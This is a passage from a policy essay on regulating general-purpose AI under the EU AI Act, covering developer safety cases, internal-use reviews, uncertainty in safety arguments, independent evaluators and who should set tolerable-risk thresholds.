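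Officials may also find it hard to compare developers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. If one developer reports that its model doubles a novice's success in a test and another reports that its model scores below an expert, the AI Office cannot tell from these results which model is more dangerous.

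### What a developer's safety case claims

Some developers now write safety cases for their models. Ziosi and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind introduced safety cases only for partial or specific risks. In November 2026, OpenAI adopted them in *Managing frontier AI risk*, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before it is released.

The review before staff use addresses a gap. Developers often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suggest that companies may largely lack internal rules for such use. A model could write code or help run experiments for months before any safety case for its public release existed.

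What a safety case shows depends on its main claim. A developer might claim that a model cannot carry out a ransomware attack unaided, or that its safeguards block nearly all attempts to misuse it. Tests can support either claim, but neither implies that the remaining risk is tolerable. Some researchers have proposed a broader claim, that the probability of the model causing a catastrophe while in use is below an acceptable threshold. This is close to Guide 51's definition of safety, but somebody has to decide what probability is acceptable.

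The broader claim is also very hard to support, because the argument itself may contain a mistake. Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and reviewers are 99% sure that the argument is right. If it is wrong, they think the chance could be 1 in 10. The overall probability is then

0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/10 ≈ 1/910.

Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. More tests of the kind already in the safety case would hardly reduce it, but a reviewer looking for a missing scenario might.

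Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases cannot replace risk modelling, because the people who write them do not set out to find every important route to harm or to estimate its probability. They would use risk models as evidence for safety cases. Ziosi and colleagues go further and leave open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, and they may create false confidence where many hazards are still unknown. That is a strong reason not to release a model on the basis of a safety case alone, but a weaker reason not to write one, since a developer without a safety case faces the same unknown hazards and has explained less of its reasoning.

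### Who reviews the case and who sets the limit

Independent review would help most if the reviewers could choose what to examine. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external assessments, the developer chooses and pays the assessor, defines the scope, and may be able to veto the publication of bad results. The European Commission's Code offers some protection to independent evaluators who study a model after release. The developer must give them free access to it, must not retaliate against those who follow the agreed rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how qualified and independent such evaluators should be.

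An evaluator can show that a developer has underestimated the damage from ransomware, but has no special authority to decide whether €2 billion of damage a year is tolerable. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. For general-purpose models, the developer sets the criteria for tolerable risk, though in the EU the AI Office can question those criteria.

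Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that a developer also takes a position when it decides what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Current rules do not require it to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Officials and the public could then compare companies, and the taxonomy would be easier to introduce than a limit on risk. However, a company could still disclose a very lenient choice and keep to it.

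Touzet and colleagues outline a more demanding system. Regulators would require developers to model their risks, independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare those results with limits on the risk society tolerates before certifying a model. They leave those limits to policymakers because they consider the choice a matter for democratic debate. Koessler and colleagues likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. Others have suggested consulting the public or panels of different interest groups.

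This division of work suits general-purpose models better than the present one does, because the people harmed by a cyberattack or an epidemic may never have used the model or dealt with its developer. Nobody can opt out of the effects of a biological weapon the way a hospital can refuse to buy a triage model whose vendor accepts too much risk.

The system would need a regulator able to challenge the calculations. When they presented the Code's safety chapter in 2025, the experts who led its drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and recruit from the leading AI companies. They expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the rules for systemic risk, but warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.
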